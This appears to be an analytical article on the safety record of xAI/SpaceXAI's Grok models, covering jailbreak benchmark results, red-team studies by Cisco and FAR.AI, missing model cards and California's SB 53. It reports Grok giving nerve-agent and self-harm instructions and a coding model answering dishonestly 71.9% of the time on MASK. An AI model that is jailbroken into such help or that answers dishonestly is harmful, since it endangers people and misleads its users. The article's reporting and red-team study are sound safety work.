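Compliance with jailbreak attempts fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6 on SpaceXAI's own collection of attacks, but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. SpaceXAI didn't explain the difference. A developer can train against its own attacks, so the public benchmark may be the better guide, though 3.9% is still low. Attacks over longer conversations succeeded 1.0% of the time. The card has no section on AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the two benchmarks on which Grok 4.20 did worst.

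SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published on 21 September, announced "an entirely new safeguard stack" without describing its parts. The company called Grok 4.7 the strongest model it had tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance, and reported that it let through 3.3% of risky requests on an internal hacking benchmark. Grok 4.6 let through 6.9%, but on an older version of the benchmark, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

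### Independent tests in 2026

Outside testers found later Grok models considerably more vulnerable to attack than these cards suggest. In May 2026, Cisco published results for 15 models, including Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Attacks over several messages succeeded against Grok 88.30% of the time without reasoning, the highest rate of any model in the test, and 43.47% with it. The rates for Anthropic's models ranged from about 11% to 16%. Single-message attacks on Grok succeeded 34.15% of the time without reasoning and 23.98% with it.

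Cisco chose many of its attacks because they work well, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Even so, the effect of reasoning is striking, as one would expect if Grok resists attacks by reasoning about its instructions. Cisco wanted to measure models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. But if xAI still put its safety prompt before every API conversation, Cisco couldn't have removed it, and the 88.30% would be the rate with that prompt in place.

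FAR.AI built a toolkit for its July test of Grok 4.5 and three other models that breaks known jailbreaks into parts and recombines them, then ran several hundred thousand prompts. Grok 4.5 was one of the two weakest models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against those two, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

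SpaceXAI's figure for Grok 4.5 on standard jailbreaks was 0.73%. This can be consistent with FAR.AI's result, because SpaceXAI averaged over a collection of attacks while FAR.AI searched for the ones that worked. FAR.AI's measure is more useful to someone worried about a determined attacker. FAR.AI ran its test in July, before Grok 4.6 and 4.7, which may well be harder to break.

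## Was it wrong to release Grok 4 in that state?

In July 2025, critics accused xAI of releasing a model with weak safeguards and of publishing almost nothing about how it had tested that model. These are separate criticisms, because a full safety report wouldn't have made Grok 4 any harder to misuse, and stronger safeguards wouldn't have told outsiders how xAI had tested it.

### Who should secure the model?

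The best defence of the safeguards is that a model reached through an API is only a component, so the business that builds a product on it should secure the product. SplxAI's results are good evidence for this, because a short, ordinary system prompt brought Grok 4 close to full marks for safety as a finance chatbot. CyberScoop noted that other language models often need some security prompting too. Even SplxAI's Dorian Granoša limited his verdict to Grok without a system prompt, which he called "not suitable for enterprise usage".

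Customers also have reasons to want light restrictions from the developer. For example, LessWrong uses language models to check posts from new accounts for spam. A moderator commented on the post about Grok 4's missing guardrails that the API had refused to process it because the text might violate OpenAI's usage policy. In a draft safety framework from February 2025, xAI suggested it might apply different controls to consumers on mobile apps than to "sophisticated businesses using APIs".

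This defence works for a bank, is weaker for a hobbyist who forgets the system prompt, and fails for a malicious customer who leaves it out on purpose.

The argument that deployers are responsible for safety also doesn't excuse xAI for the Grok app, where xAI itself was the deployer. Someone in crisis who opens the app can't add a better system prompt. The self-harm instructions in the LessWrong post almost certainly came from the app, so by that argument xAI was responsible for them.

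### Do refusals only protect the brand?

One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that refusals have almost nothing to do with existential risk, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humanity. The commenter thought refusals mostly protect a company's brand. Anyone can get a language model to write hideous things before its developer trains it to behave well, and that training does nothing to stop a much stronger successor from taking over. In the commenter's view, the model's capability is what matters, so people should regret that Musk is building frontier models at all. The commenter also guessed that training models to be harmless might be slightly bad for safety, since a model that never refuses could be more useful for supervising other AI systems.

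Another commenter replied that capability matters more, but that the fact that Grok would explain how to make a nerve agent still showed negligence compared with other AI companies. The response was that "ignoring safety theater is not negligence."

That answer became harder to defend in August, when xAI published its model card. xAI had found that Grok 4 was strong in biology and chemistry, and it was relying on safeguards to stop the model from helping with weapons. A commenter later concluded that if those safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic precaution it had tried to take. The commenter would have been more reassured if xAI had openly dismissed its misuse safeguards as theatre, but xAI maintained that they worked.

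The post's author mostly agreed about existential risk but worried more that Grok might push people in crisis towards suicide or violence. The author thought better resistance to jailbreaks would at least make harmful responses somewhat harder to get. Someone replied that the particular instructions in the post seemed unlikely to seriously harm anyone, and that a plain answer was better than one shaped by the model's own sense of propriety. Neither side had data on how vulnerable people use Grok, so the exchange didn't settle much.

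The brand argument is fairly persuasive about extinction, but much less so about smaller disasters. xAI's draft framework focused on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A chemical attack on that scale wouldn't threaten humanity's survival, but it would do more than damage a company's brand.

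Zach Stein-Perlman, though very critical of xAI's safety policy, gave three reasons why misuse through an API is a relatively small problem:

- A safeguard on one model achieves little if the attacker can get the same help from a model with downloadable weights, a stolen model or a badly protected competitor.
- Developers largely know how to prevent misuse.
- People will notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies can then stop offering the models widely.

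The point about alternatives is strong, but it applies least to the most capable models, and xAI was advertising Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. The last point depends on someone watching for misuse, and Stein-Perlman himself thought xAI seemed to lack a plan for detecting and responding to it.

### What had xAI promised to publish?

xAI had made a public promise about safety reporting more than a year before Grok 4. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists xAI among the companies that agreed to them. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. The companies also committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to being open about their risk assessments,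 according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI's February 2025 framework was only a draft. Its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and it was meant for "future models not currently in development". Whether that included Grok 4 depends on when xAI began work on the model. The draft also promised an updated version within three months. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported that xAI had missed this deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project had noticed. The finished framework came out in August, about six months after the draft.

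In the draft, xAI wrote that it intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release. It also planned to run benchmarks for dangerous knowledge before public deployment, and to have internal and external red teams attack the safeguards. Grok 4 clearly lacked adequate safeguards when xAI released it in July, although xAI could say that none of these plans strictly applied to that model.

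xAI released Grok 4 without a model card and didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major AI companies. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both men worked for competitors, but anyone could verify that xAI had not published a model card.

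Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, disputed the claim that xAI had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not share the results.

His reply answers the claim that xAI ran no tests, but it may make the charge about safeguards worse. If the pre-release tests showed the same strength in biology and chemistry that xAI reported in August, the company knew in July that Grok 4 needed good safeguards and released it anyway. If the tests didn't show that strength, Marks was right to ask whether xAI had run them properly. xAI could have answered him by publishing the results.

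xAI's best defence on disclosure is that its competitors were often late too. Nolan reported that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying safety reports. OpenAI decided not to publish one at all for GPT-4.1, which it didn't consider a frontier model. Grok 4's card is dated exactly six weeks after the release, which is less of an outlier than the July criticism suggested.

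But xAI hadn't published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, so in July outsiders had little reason to expect a model card. When xAI did publish one, it described safeguards that the company was apparently still adding that month, so readers couldn't learn from it how well protected Grok 4 had been during its first six weeks on sale.

xAI then broke its new framework almost immediately. About a week after publishing it, the company released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on the MASK benchmark. The framework's limit for release was 50%. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception for coding models. Stein-Perlman pointed out the violation, and told The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding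 Model* (2025) that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is a little harsh, since the figure came from xAI's own model card, though xAI didn't acknowledge there that it had crossed its limit.

### The government contract

On 14 July 2025, the day SplxAI published its test, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that xAI also announced Grok for Government and its addition to the General Services Administration's purchasing schedule, from which other federal agencies can buy.

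The timing made both charges more serious. If the deployer has to secure the model, a government agency needs to know what the model can do and what protections it has, and xAI hadn't published either. The Defense Department has its own security specialists and could have asked xAI for test results privately, so it may have known the risks when it bought Grok, despite the missing card. The General Services Administration had also reportedly been testing Grok in an isolated environment. The missing card probably mattered more for smaller agencies, which may not have the staff to run their own tests.

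### What must a developer publish now?

xAI's promises about safety reports were voluntary in July 2025. California has since made some of this reporting compulsory through SB 53, which the state enacted on 29 September 2025. It applies from 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A model card counts if it contains the required information. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish and follow a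 safety framework. Violations of the law carry civil penalties.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for safeguards. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers only have to disclose whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore still legally release a model as poorly protected as Grok 4 was in July 2025, provided that it published the right documents and the release complied with its own framework. The law would have addressed the charge about disclosure but done little about the one about safeguards. Its definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't cover a chatbot giving one person self-harm instructions.

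The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. As part of SpaceX, xAI almost certainly exceeds the revenue threshold. The computing threshold is harder for outsiders to check. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on 25 of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data and computing, because it had disclosed so little. But xAI seems to accept that the law applies to it, since it wrote in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 December 2025, that the framework complies with the act.

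That version kept the August limits on restricted biology and chemistry queries and on dishonesty, and SB 53 made them legally enforceable. If xAI released another model that failed the MASK limit on dishonesty while this framework applied, the company could face a penalty as well as criticism.

xAI (2026) soon dropped these limits in a new framework, effective 30 June, which has no numerical thresholds. It draws on the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The framework covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Evaluations are "a precondition for release", and xAI will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after weighing all the evidence, including test attacks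 by human experts.

The new approach partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about relying on an average over a fixed list of requests, because xAI can now consider a successful attack even when the average looks good. It is also much harder to enforce. Anyone can compare 71.9% with a limit of 50%, but it is difficult to prove that a company broke a promise to use its overall judgement. SB 53 allows this kind of change if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

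xAI has meanwhile gone to court over a different California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. The case isn't about safety testing, but similar arguments about compelled speech could come up against other transparency laws.

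### Did Grok 4.5 come with a model card?

Grok 4.5 was an early test of whether SpaceXAI would publish its safety results on time. The company launched it on 8 July 2026, almost exactly a year after Grok 4. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that the model came with no model card and no safety benchmarks. Park dated the public launch 9 July, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July and announced that developers could use the model through the API that day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported the launch on 8 July.

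The launch post contains many coding results but doesn't mention a model card or any safety test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. Park's report was therefore right about the launch, but repeating it now without mentioning the later card gives the false impression that SpaceXAI never published one.

A delay of six days is much better than six weeks. But SB 53 has no grace period, and it counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it. If Grok 4.5 exceeds the computing threshold, which is likely for a model trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, SpaceXAI's public report was due on 8 July. The launch post gave the release date and the intended uses but nothing about catastrophic risk. Unless the company had published that information elsewhere by then, it appears to have missed the legal deadline.

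SpaceXAI didn't explain the gap. It may have been preparing the card for Grok 4.5's EU release, which it had delayed at launch and expected in mid-July, about when the card appeared. The card also shows some signs of haste. The first version gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on a test of hacking ability because the model had refused to take part. SpaceXAI changed that score to 78.1% when it revised the card on 20 July.
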